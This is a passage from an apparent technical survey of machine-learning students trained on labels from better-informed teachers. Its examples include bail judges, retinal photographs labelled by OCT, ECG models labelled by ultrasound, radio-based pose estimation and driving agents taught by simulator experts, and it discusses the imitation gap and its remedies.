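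Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which judges could learn from feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, linear models of the judges were more valid than the judges by .07 on average, and were more valid in 42 of the tasks. The average difference was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10. Three pathologists who rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from real biopsy slides were .01 more valid than their models.

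Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the models' average lead to .23. The ordering also reversed, as their lead was now .22 over experts and .17 over novices. The correction can't have caused the reversal, because the uncorrected figures in the same analysis were already .13 and .02. That analysis used 44 of the tasks and combined the parts of the lens model equation differently. Whether the models' lead is smaller over experts than over novices therefore depends on which studies one includes and how one averages them. Only one of the studies compared experts and novices on the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and the models had no lead there.

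### Bail judges and the predicted judge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail judges, who see more than the case file. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date. The file (x) contains the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The judge's extra information (z) includes the defendant's demeanour and clothing, and details that the judge hears but nobody records. The label (g) is release or jail, and the truth (y) is whether the defendant would miss court if released.

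"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses data on 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, with about a quarter set aside for a final test. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and it makes judges hard to evaluate because their own decisions determine which outcomes are visible.

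To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency and started with the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, because their outcomes are all known. A model then chose which of these defendants to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter group would have. Since the groups heard similar cases, the model's results can be compared with those of the stricter judges.

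One model learned from outcomes and ranked defendants by their risk of missing court. A second, called the predicted judge, learned only from the judges' decisions and ranked defendants by how likely judges were to jail them. The table shows how much each model reduced missed court dates, compared with the most lenient judges.

| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Actual judges | Predicted judge | Model trained on outcomes |
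|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The predicted judge, a model trained on judges' decisions, outperformed the real judges at every level and closed between a third and a half of the gap between them and the model trained on outcomes. At least part of the remaining gap comes from errors the model learned from the judges, such as giving too little weight to the defendant's criminal record.

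The predicted judge might have outperformed the real judges only because it pooled many judges, as the average of Goldberg's clinicians did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These individual models also outperformed the real judges. However, they were compared with groups of judges, while Goldberg compared each clinician with a model of that same clinician, which is a cleaner test. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, a predicted judge again did better than the real ones.

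### Is the judges' private evidence noise?

Economists usually assume that people depart from a predictable pattern because they know something the researcher doesn't. On that assumption, the predicted judge, a model trained on judges' decisions, has less information than a real judge and should do worse. It did better without learning from outcomes, so Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges must misuse what they see in court. They conclude that the unrecorded factors, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, create noise rather than signal.

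The result supports a weaker conclusion, that the departures do more harm than good overall. A judge can have useful private evidence and still lose to a model of herself. Suppose she hears 200 cases with two kinds of file and jails 100 defendants:

| | She jails | She releases |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk file (40 of 100 would miss court) | 70, of whom 30 would miss court | 30, of whom 10 would |
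| Low-risk file (10 of 100 would miss court) | 30, of whom 5 would miss court | 70, of whom 5 would |

Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants, half of them with high-risk files, and jails 70 of that half and 30 of the others. Her decisions prevent 35 missed court dates. A model trained to predict her decisions learns that she jails defendants with high-risk files more often. If it must also choose 100 defendants to jail, it chooses everyone with a high-risk file and prevents 40 missed dates. Yet among defendants with identical files, those she jails are more likely to miss court if released than those she frees. The rates are 43% against 33% for high-risk files and 17% against 7% for low-risk ones. She therefore has useful evidence that isn't in the file, but she lets it override the file too often.

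With only 70 places in jail, the best plan would use both the file and her judgment. Jailing the 70 high-risk defendants she picked would prevent 30 missed court dates, while jailing 70 high-risk defendants at random would prevent 28. A model trained on x and g can't make this improvement because it can't recover her reasons for choosing between defendants with the same file.

The choice of target also matters, because a judge's decision to jail someone she expects to be violent may look like noise to a researcher who counts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also reduce rearrests, including for violent crimes. This makes the narrow target less worrying for the model trained on outcomes, but it does not show what the judges were reacting to when they departed from their usual pattern.

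The comparison also starts from defendants whom lenient judges had already chosen to release. Those judges had seen the defendants in court, so the model benefits from their private evidence before it makes its own choices. In a further simulation, the predicted judge decided every case and again did better than the real judges. But such a simulation relies on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, usually based on released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges see but the file omits. If judges jail every young defendant with such a tattoo, estimates based on the young defendants they release will make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

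"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that the model trained on outcomes would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. This estimate relies on guesses about whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released. The guesses are least reliable for defendants whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed. Under the worst-case assumption that all of these defendants would miss court, the reduction is still 14.4%. The paper does not report such a bound for the predicted judge.

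The economist Ashesh Rambachan uses the same New York data to test for errors while allowing judges to have any private evidence. He asks whether a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate predictions based on the file and on facts that only she sees. If no such facts could explain her decisions, she is making systematic mistakes about the file itself. According to The Jerusalem Post, the average judge makes such mistakes on 24% of defendants when the test accounts for the defendant's race and whether the charge is a felony. These mistakes depend on recorded facts, so a model trained on the judge's decisions would reproduce them.

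In some courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study in which judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The judges had information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and the defendant's mental health, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, so the private evidence was more than noise for some judges.

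### A test for useful expertise

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for whether an expert's judgments contain information about y that isn't in x. Comparing the expert's overall accuracy with a model's can't show this. The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical x and randomly swaps the expert's judgments within pairs. If the judgments contain no extra information, the swaps should leave their accuracy about the same on average. If the original judgments are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, that is evidence that the expert is using information that isn't in x.

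In the bail example, suppose the judge jailed one defendant and released another, both with high-risk files. Swapping the two decisions changes her accuracy only if exactly one of the defendants would miss court. In such pairs, she jailed the one who would miss court 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if she had no private evidence. Given enough pairs, this test would detect her skill even though the model of her decisions is more accurate than she is. However, the test requires knowing what both defendants would do if released, and real bail data don't show this for the one who was jailed.

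Hospitals can often follow up patients whichever decision a doctor makes. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors either admitted or sent home. A standard screening score uses a short list of measurements to estimate which of these patients are at low risk. As in the bail example, the doctors' decisions contained information about outcomes that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. This suggests that a hospital could do better by combining the score with the doctor's judgment than by using either alone.

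The test shows that useful information exists, but not what it is or how much it would improve decisions. If the paired patients differ slightly in x, the doctor may appear to have private evidence when she is only reacting to that difference.

In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for cases where an expert's judgment would help. They group patients whom a set of predictive models cannot usefully tell apart, then check whether doctors can. In a chest X-ray task, the algorithms were often more accurate than radiologists on average, but radiologists' judgments could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. If this benefit depends on evidence outside the student's input, a radiologist would have to stay involved when the system is in use.

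### When noisy decisions help to correct a bias

A model can average out an expert's inconsistency, but Cowgill (2018) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that this inconsistency can also help an algorithm correct the expert's bias. He considers a company that screens job applications and learns how good a candidate is only after an interview. If a screener undervalues graduates of little-known colleges and is perfectly consistent, she never interviews any, so the company never learns of her mistake. An inconsistent screener interviews a few by accident, and their results reveal the mistake.

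The argument requires outcomes as well as decisions. An algorithm that learns only from whom the screener chose would copy her average preference, however noisy she was. Outcomes don't always help enough, either. Suppose 20% of interviewed candidates from famous colleges pass and 40% of those from little-known colleges would. The screener interviews half of the first group. If the company counts every rejected application as a failure, the average label for famous colleges is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For little-known colleges, it depends on how often she makes an exception:

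| Share of little-known-college applicants interviewed | Average label | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | To prefer famous colleges, as she does |
| 25% | 0.10 | To treat the groups alike |
| 30% | 0.12 | To prefer little-known colleges |

Cowgill's model likewise implies that algorithms remove a bias only if the human decisions are noisy enough, and otherwise preserve it or make it worse. In a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, the candidates an algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer. The gains came mainly from unconventional candidates, such as those without referrals or degrees from elite colleges, whom the company had previously judged in a noisy and biased way. The experiment supports the argument but did not vary the noise.

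If the company trains only on candidates it interviewed, even a few exceptions can reveal the bias, provided they are accidental. But suppose the screener made exceptions for applicants whose cover letters impressed her, and the algorithm never sees the letters. If she is a good judge of letters, these applicants will do better in interviews than others from the same colleges would have, and the algorithm will overrate applicants from those colleges.

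## Images and radio signals labelled with a better instrument

A teacher's evidence is easier to study when it is a reading from a second instrument. Some medical programs read a cheap test but are trained on the results of an expensive one, and some radio sensors are trained to detect body positions using labels from a camera. By contrast, nobody records what a judge notices in court, so researchers can only infer its value from her decisions.

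### Retinal thickness from a flat photograph

In diabetic macular edema, fluid leaks into the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision, and the retina thickens. Doctors rely largely on optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, to decide whether to treat it. OCT costs too much for most screening programmes, which use ordinary photographs of the retina instead. Graders search the photographs for hard exudates, small fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling.

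Exudates are a poor guide to diabetic macular edema. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, cite one study in which only 42% of patients with exudates had edema on OCT, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema had no exudates. They therefore trained a neural network on photographs (x) with labels (g) from OCT scans (z).

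The data came from 7,072 eyes at a hospital in Bangkok, each with one photograph and a scan. Two doctors measured retinal thickness at the centre of the macula on each scan, and an eye counted as positive if the thickness was 250 micrometres or more. The network trained on 6,039 of the photographs and never received a scan.

On the other 1,033 photographs, from different patients, the network had an AUC of 0.89, which is the chance that it ranks a random eye with edema above a random eye without it. Three retinal specialists who graded the same photographs detected 82–85% of the eyes with edema and correctly cleared 45–50% of those without it. At a similar detection rate, 85%, the network correctly cleared 80%. In 1,000 such photographs, about 272 would be of eyes with edema. Among the other 728, the network would raise 146 false alarms and each specialist between 364 and 400.

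### How the network beat the specialists

The photographs must have contained the useful patterns, because the network receives no other input. It learned which patterns mattered from labels based on the OCT scans. The rule about exudates dates from before OCT became the standard, and a network trained on grades that follow this rule would reproduce its false alarms. With OCT labels, the average label for photographs that look alike is close to the true rate of edema among them.

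Part of the network's lead therefore comes from having learned from a better target than the specialists did, not from sharper perception. The network kept its lead under other common exudate criteria. But Varadarajan and colleagues did not test specialists who had practised on photographs with the OCT results as feedback, who might have narrowed the gap.

To find where the signal was, they trained new networks on circular crops. A circle around the centre of the macula with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter gave an AUC of 0.75, and a radius of one disc diameter gave more than 0.85. Circles around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, needed a radius of 2.5 disc diameters to pass 0.8, and at that size they included much of the macula. The signal is therefore mostly near the centre of the macula, but the experiment does not show what it looks like.

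The network still missed 15% of the eyes with edema. Only 35% of the missed eyes were borderline cases, with a thickness below 275 micrometres. The network probably missed some of the rest because a single photograph does not record depth. It may have missed others because it had too little training data, since accuracy was still rising with the number of training photographs.

### The retinal model in other clinics

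Varadarajan and colleagues also tested the network on 990 photographs from the United States. It detected only 57% of the eyes with edema, but human graders detected only 55%, and the network correctly identified more of the eyes without edema (91% against 79%). The camera, the OCT machine and the definition of edema had all changed, so the lower detection rate does not measure the network's deterioration alone.

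In *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema*, Liu, Ali and colleagues (2022) tested the original network and a new version on patients being screened in three countries. The new version was trained on 1.17 million pairs of photographs and scans, about 99% of them from one London hospital, where another neural network had measured the scans.

| Patients | Original AUC | New AUC | New version: edema found / others cleared | Expert graders: edema found / others cleared |
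|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.73 | 0.86 | 71% / 86% | 66% / 57% |
| India | 0.74 | 0.89 | 84% / 77% | 72% / 44% |
| Thailand | 0.93 | 0.96 | 100% / 66% | 77% / 78% |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.88 | 81% / 80% | 70% / 59% |

The original network did well only in Thailand, where the test patients came from the hospital that had supplied its training data. A similar network had an AUC of 0.97 on photographs from the same drug trials that it trained on, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Given the results in Australia and India, such a score is not a reliable forecast for other clinics. The new version did much better in those two countries, but more data may not be the whole explanation, because it also had a different architecture and extra training tasks.

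OCT labels can also contain inherited errors. The 2020 study used one thickness threshold for everyone, but healthy retinas tend to be thicker in men, so this wrongly labels more men than women as ill. A network could learn this error because retinal photographs contain clues to a patient's sex. Liu and colleagues used separate thresholds for men and women and for different OCT machines.

### Heart disease from an electrical tracing

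EchoNext, a program developed at Columbia University and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, applies the same approach to the heart. Its input is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, and its labels come from ultrasound, which shows the heart's valves, walls and pumping. Pierre Elias, who led the work, recalls learning in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal structural heart disease. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, an article from the department behind the program, reports that EchoNext trained on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 230,000 patients. On 3,200 ECGs, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 64% for 13 cardiologists.

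The developers then ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound, without telling their doctors. It marked about 7,500 as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these had an ultrasound anyway, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the rest could have found about 2,000 more cases. That estimate assumes disease was equally common among patients whose doctors saw no reason to scan them, the same selective labels problem as in the bail studies. NewYork-Presbyterian is now running a prospective trial called SAGE in emergency departments.

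Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients from a hospital that had no part in its training. Its AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on its own test data. It was best at detecting a weak right ventricle (0.837) and worst at detecting a thickened heart wall (0.679). It did better on severe thickening, so mild thickening, which ultrasound measures directly, seems to change an ECG very little.

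The ultrasound labels are also flawed, because they count a valve as healthy if the report does not grade it. This did little harm in EchoNext's own hospitals, which almost always recorded a grade. At the new hospital, most reports gave no grade for leakage of the aortic valve. The AUC for this condition was 0.730 when blanks counted as healthy and 0.634 among graded reports only. Otabor and colleagues treat the two figures as bounds. The first is too high because the network gives low scores to many ungraded patients, all of whom the label counts as healthy. A network trained on such reports would partly learn who gets a grade, since doctors are more likely to record one for patients who seem ill.

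EchoNext-Mini's probabilities for single conditions were also far too high. Only 0.6% of the patients had a significant build-up of fluid around the heart, but the average prediction was 39%. The probabilities were also too high on the model's own test data, so the new hospital was not the cause. A student that had learned the average label would not make this mistake. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected it by shifting each prediction according to how common the condition was in the training data. That correction would be right if training had given ill and healthy patients equal total weight.

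### Body poses from radio reflections

People can mark the joints of a body in a photograph, but hardly anyone could mark them on a map of radio echoes. In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore attached a web camera to a radio sensor. A vision program, OpenPose, found the people in each camera image and produced a map for each of 14 body parts, showing how likely the part was to be at each point. Their network, RF-Pose, learned to reproduce these maps from the radio echoes, which were synchronized with the camera images to within 7 milliseconds on average.

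The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus, and tested RF-Pose in places not used for training. People marked the correct poses by hand on 1,000 images of visible scenes and on another 1,000 examples with a wall in the way. For the second group, eight additional cameras recorded the people behind the wall. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many people the program detected correctly with how many it detected falsely.

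| How closely a pose must match | OpenPose, visible scenes | RF-Pose, visible scenes | RF-Pose, through walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 77.8 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| Strictly | 72.6 | 70.7 | 66.1 |
| Average of ten standards | 68.8 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

By the loose standard, the student, RF-Pose, clearly beat its teacher, OpenPose. OpenPose sometimes draws a skeleton on a poster or on a reflection in a window. A poster does not echo like a person, and little in the radio signal predicts these mistakes, so training mostly filtered them out. The student also had evidence the teacher lacked, because RF-Pose uses 3.3 seconds of echoes while OpenPose judges one image at a time.

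Lost detail matters more by the strict standard. The sensor separates directions only to within 15 degrees, or about 1.3 metres at a distance of 5 metres. RF-Pose located heads and hips slightly better than OpenPose but was much worse for wrists (51.9 against 61.5) and ankles (54.7 against 68.3), which reflect less and move faster.

At these wavelengths the body acts like a mirror, so a limb at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the sensor and briefly disappears. A longer recording recovers some of the detail, raising the average score from 30.8 with only a fifth of a second of echoes to 62.4.

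### Why walls did not matter

OpenPose could not have labelled anyone behind a wall, and RF-Pose never trained on such scenes. RF-Pose could still find people there because a wall weakens a radio signal without changing its structure much. The network also applies the same filters at every position, so a person behind a wall resembles the unobstructed people it learned from. In a separate test with 100 people, a classifier used only RF-Pose's output to identify which person was walking, with 84.4% accuracy through a wall and 83.4% without one.

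Leaving these scenes out of the training data was essential. If Zhao and colleagues had included them with the camera's labels, every person behind a wall would have been labelled "nobody there". Because the wall itself shows up in the echoes, the student could have learned to recognise exactly when the camera's view was blocked and to report nobody there, an error inherited from its teacher.

RF-Pose fails in some situations where a camera might not. Metal cabinets block its signal, it mixes up people who stand close together, and it cannot detect one person behind another. Its range is about 12 metres.

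### Camera faults and unfamiliar rooms

Some of the camera's blind spots remain in the training data. *WiFlow* (2026), which estimates poses from WiFi signals, also takes its labels from OpenPose. When a person's own body hides a joint, OpenPose may miss it and record its coordinates as zero. Which joints are hidden depends on the person's posture, which the WiFi signal partly reveals. If a wrist is at 200 pixels and OpenPose misses it in a tenth of the frames with that posture, a student trained with squared loss learns the average, 180. *WiFlow* repairs these gaps in the labels before training.

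Even with correct labels, a student can learn to rely on conditions that later change. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting*, point out that a calibrated camera system gives the same pose wherever the WiFi devices stand, whereas the WiFi signal depends on both the pose and the devices' positions. A network trained on a few layouts can memorize how signals map to poses in those layouts, and it then fails when someone moves a transmitter. RF-Pose avoided this problem because its camera and radio were one unit. Jia and colleagues instead measure the devices' positions and give them to the network as an extra input. In tests with 21 people and seven layouts, this reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions by more than 60% compared with earlier methods.

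Locating joints in a new room is still difficult. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) reports average joint errors of 248, 428 and 296 millimetres when a network trains in two environments and is tested in a third. These errors are about half those of the baseline, but the largest is longer than a forearm.

Recording new pairs of radar echoes and camera poses for every room and sensor is expensive, so *MIMORPHEUS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real pairs to generate artificial echoes for any pose. Adding these to the training data lowered the error of four pose estimators by 6.8% to 11.2%. The network's training poses come from a camera model, so if that model consistently misplaces a joint, the artificial pairs will repeat the mistake.

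## Driving agents and robots taught by an expert that sees the full state

Unlike a program that reads X-rays, a program that drives a car affects what it sees next. Each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image, and one bad action can lead to situations that its training data never covered. Researchers often train such programs in a simulator, where a teacher can read the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The teacher then trains a student that receives only camera images. Here, the teacher's label g is an action.

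### Learning by Cheating

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, used this method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their training has two stages:

1. The teacher network receives a map of the scene from above, showing the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learns to predict the car's next few positions by copying four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot.
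2. The student network receives the image from one forward-facing camera and learns to predict the same positions as the teacher.

Both networks also receive the car's speed and a command, such as "turn left". The student first trains on the autopilot's recorded drives. Then it drives by itself while the teacher labels every situation it gets into. This standard technique, called DAgger, teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes. The teacher can also label each situation for all four possible commands at once, so in the middle of a left turn the student also learns what it should do if the command were to turn right.

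The student completed every route in CARLA's original benchmark when tested in a town and weather it had never trained on. The best earlier program had completed 90% of the hardest routes. On NoCrash, which counts any serious collision as a failure, the student completed 85% of the routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier program.

Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered:

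| Training method | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Student copies the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Student copies the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Student copies the teacher on its own drives | 64% |
| Recorded drives, with labels for all four commands | 96% |
| Own drives, with labels for all four commands | 100% |

A teacher with a map helped only because it could label any situation and any command, which a recording of good driving cannot do.

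### Why the student could keep up

The teacher's map showed little that the camera missed. The car sat at the bottom edge of the map, so the map mainly covered the road ahead. The map was also a snapshot, so it did not give the speeds of other vehicles. The information only the teacher had was therefore mostly about objects hidden behind other objects.

Results from a newer version of CARLA support this explanation. In a new town but familiar weather, the student completed 100%, 94% and 51% of the NoCrash routes in empty, regular and dense traffic, and the teacher completed 100%, 95% and 46%. In unfamiliar weather, the student's scores fell to 70%, 62% and 39%. The teacher's map does not show the weather, and its scores barely changed. Light rain at sunset hides few cars, so the student probably failed to recognize things that were still visible. More varied training images could correct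 this.

Chen and colleagues also tried reconstructing the map from the camera image and passing it to a driving network. This approach completed at most 65% of the routes in a comparable test, because even slightly unfamiliar images produced wrong maps, which made the driving network fail. Learning the teacher's decisions was evidently easier than recovering all the evidence behind them.

### The imitation gap

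Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study imitation when the teacher's decisions depend on things the student cannot see. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the researchers call the difference between the teacher's policy and the imitating student's policy the imitation gap. They prove that a sufficiently flexible student learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the student. This is the average of the teacher's labels given x, with actions as the labels.

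Their example of the harm this can do is a room with N doors. The first door opens only with a long code, which never changes, and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and each of the rest has a reward of −2. The teacher knows which door has the 2 and always opens it. To the student, every round looks the same, so it learns to choose among the N − 1 unlocked doors at random. Its average reward is

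[2 − 2(N − 2)]/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

With four doors, the teacher earns 2 and the student loses two thirds of a point on average. An agent that knew the code but not the lucky door would earn 1 every time by using the first door. The student never learns to do this because the teacher never uses that door.

An average of good actions can be a bad action. Averaging does no such harm when the answer is an estimate scored by its distance from the truth, as with the look-alike X-rays. Suppose a truck has stopped in the road and only the teacher can see which side is clear. Across many such cases, the teacher steers 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. A student that learns steering angles with squared loss averages the two and drives straight into the truck. A student that learns the probability of each angle and samples one picks the wrong side half the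 time. Either student would do better to slow down until it can see past the truck, but the teacher can already see which side is clear, so it has no reason to demonstrate this.

### Experts do not look for what they already know

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, illustrate this gap with a classic problem about two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it earns 10 points, and opening the door with a tiger behind it loses 100. Listening at the doors uses up 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows never listens, because she would only lose a point. A student that copies her opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average, while an agent that listens first earns 9. More demonstrations would not help, since none of them would include listening.

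The same thing can happen with human experts. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of fruit pickers, who can feel whether a fruit is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch should turn a fruit around and look at the other side when it is unsure, but the pickers never demonstrate this.

Copying the teacher can also make a search very slow. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only nearby cells, so when it imitates the teacher, it steps left or right with equal probability until it gets close to an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the student sees one cell ahead, the teacher needs 10 steps. Walking toward one end and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 steps on average. The imitating student needs an average of 91, by a standard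 random-walk calculation.

### Weighing imitation against reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. It can discover actions that the teacher never takes, but it is often slow. ADVISOR, the remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines it with imitation and decides state by state how much each should count. Its loss is

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss).

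To set w, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy on the student's input by imitation alone. The weight is w = exp(−αd), where d measures how far the teacher's action probabilities are from the auxiliary policy's, and α is a setting. If the teacher always picks one action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability p, then w = p^α. With α = 4, an action that the auxiliary policy predicts with 99% probability gets a weight of 0.96. If the teacher chooses one of three doors that the auxiliary policy considers equally likely, the weight is 0.01, so the student learns almost entirely from reward there.

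| Task and measure | Imitation | Reward | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned doors, average reward | −0.59 | 0 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Crossing lava, with a teacher that acts randomly near the goal, average reward | 0.02 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Walking to a given point in a 3D building, success | 76.7% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a type of object in a 3D building, success | 13.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

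On the doors task, reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the reward for entering a wrong code. It almost never finds a long code by chance, so ADVISOR's success presumably relied on the teacher, which supplies the code once the student has chosen the first door. On the object-finding task, reinforcement learning alone ended slightly ahead of ADVISOR, although ADVISOR's success rate was twice as high after a tenth of the training.

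ADVISOR's weight measures whether the student can predict the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. The random actions in the lava task are unpredictable, so they get little weight. If the teacher made the same mistake every time in a state the student can recognize, the weight would approach 1 and the student would copy the mistake. ADVISOR reduces the harm from lost signal and random errors but does not protect against inherited error. It also needs a reward during training.

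### Estimating the hidden quantity from experience

A student can sometimes work out what the teacher knew from the results of its own actions. Rapid motor adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea for walking robots. When a robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement depends on how slippery the ground is and how much the robot is carrying, so the difference between the commanded and actual movement reveals something about the ground and the load.

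In simulation, the teacher receives 17 values describing the environment, including the friction, the load and the strength of each motor. A network compresses them into eight numbers, and the walking policy learns to use these by reinforcement learning. A second network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's own states and actions. It trains on walks where the robot relies on these predictions, so its training data includes clumsy walking. The real robot uses the predictions in place of the 17 values.

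| Policy, tested in simulation | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true facts | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
| Predicts the 17 facts themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the prediction network turned off | 52.1% |

RMA closed about 80% of the gap between the cautious policy and the policy given the true facts. Predicting the facts themselves worked much worse. Different combinations of facts can affect the robot's movement in the same way, so the student can't tell them apart and doesn't need to. As with the reconstructed driving map, the student needed only the part of the evidence that changes the action.

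A real robot running RMA crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts and walked on sand and mud without a failure. It walked down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, though it had never trained on stairs. The robot has no camera, so it learns about a step only by stepping off it. RMA works for friction because ordinary walking reveals it with little risk, but in the tiger problem, an agent that finds the tiger by accident does so by opening the wrong door.

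### Inferring what the expert wanted

Vuorio and colleagues address cases where the student must explore but has no reward to learn from. Their method first infers from the demonstrations which outcomes the expert values, taking into account that she knew something hidden from the student. The designer then specifies which states are safe to explore and an approximate penalty for exploring. Finally, the student learns in a simulator to maximize the inferred reward while uncertain about the hidden fact.

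In the tiger problem, the demonstrations show that the expert wants the gold, and the designer's estimate of what listening is worth determines how long the student listens. If the designer sets the penalty for listening too high, the student opens a door too soon. If the designer values listening as much as the gold, the student listens forever. In a larger maze that the student saw as an image, it did about as well as a student trained on a hand-written reward over a range of estimates between these extremes.

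The designer therefore supplies the information missing from the demonstrations. This is reasonable when the ways to explore are obvious, but Vuorio and colleagues tested the method only on small problems and gave it the correct formula for updating beliefs about the hidden fact.

### Evidence from driving

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (*IGDrivSim*, 2024) looked for the imitation gap in recordings of human drivers. They began with a maze in which the expert always sees the goal and the student sees only nearby cells. The student failed to learn a good policy from this expert, but it quickly learned the best policy possible with its limited view from an expert with the same view. Since only the expert's view changed, this is clear evidence that the extra information caused the failure.

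The driving experiments used about 150,000 recorded scenes from American cities and restricted what the student could see. They compared imitation alone with a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning that penalized collisions and leaving the road. The table shows the share of test scenes with each kind of failure.

| Student's view | Collision, imitation | Collision, with penalties | Off-road, imitation | Off-road, with penalties |
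|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Circle of 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Circle of 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Forward cone of 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Grislain and colleagues attribute the benefit of the penalties to the imitation gap, but the table is weak evidence for this. Penalties for collisions and leaving the road should reduce both even if student and expert see the same things, and the penalties also helped when the student had the full view. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recording lacks some things human drivers perceive, such as the sound of a horn. But limiting imitation to a 4-metre circle raised collisions by only two points and slightly reduced off-road driving, so the size of the gap did not determine how much harm it did.

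The result with the forward cone is more convincing. The penalties made that student drive more safely, though less like the human drivers. In general, students trained with penalties braked hard when something came into view, whereas the humans had seen it earlier and slowed gently.

### When to copy an informed expert

If a reward is available, a designer can train the student directly, without a teacher. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 16 tasks. Copying a teacher that sees the full state was not always better, but it had clear advantages on difficult tasks and gave more consistent results.

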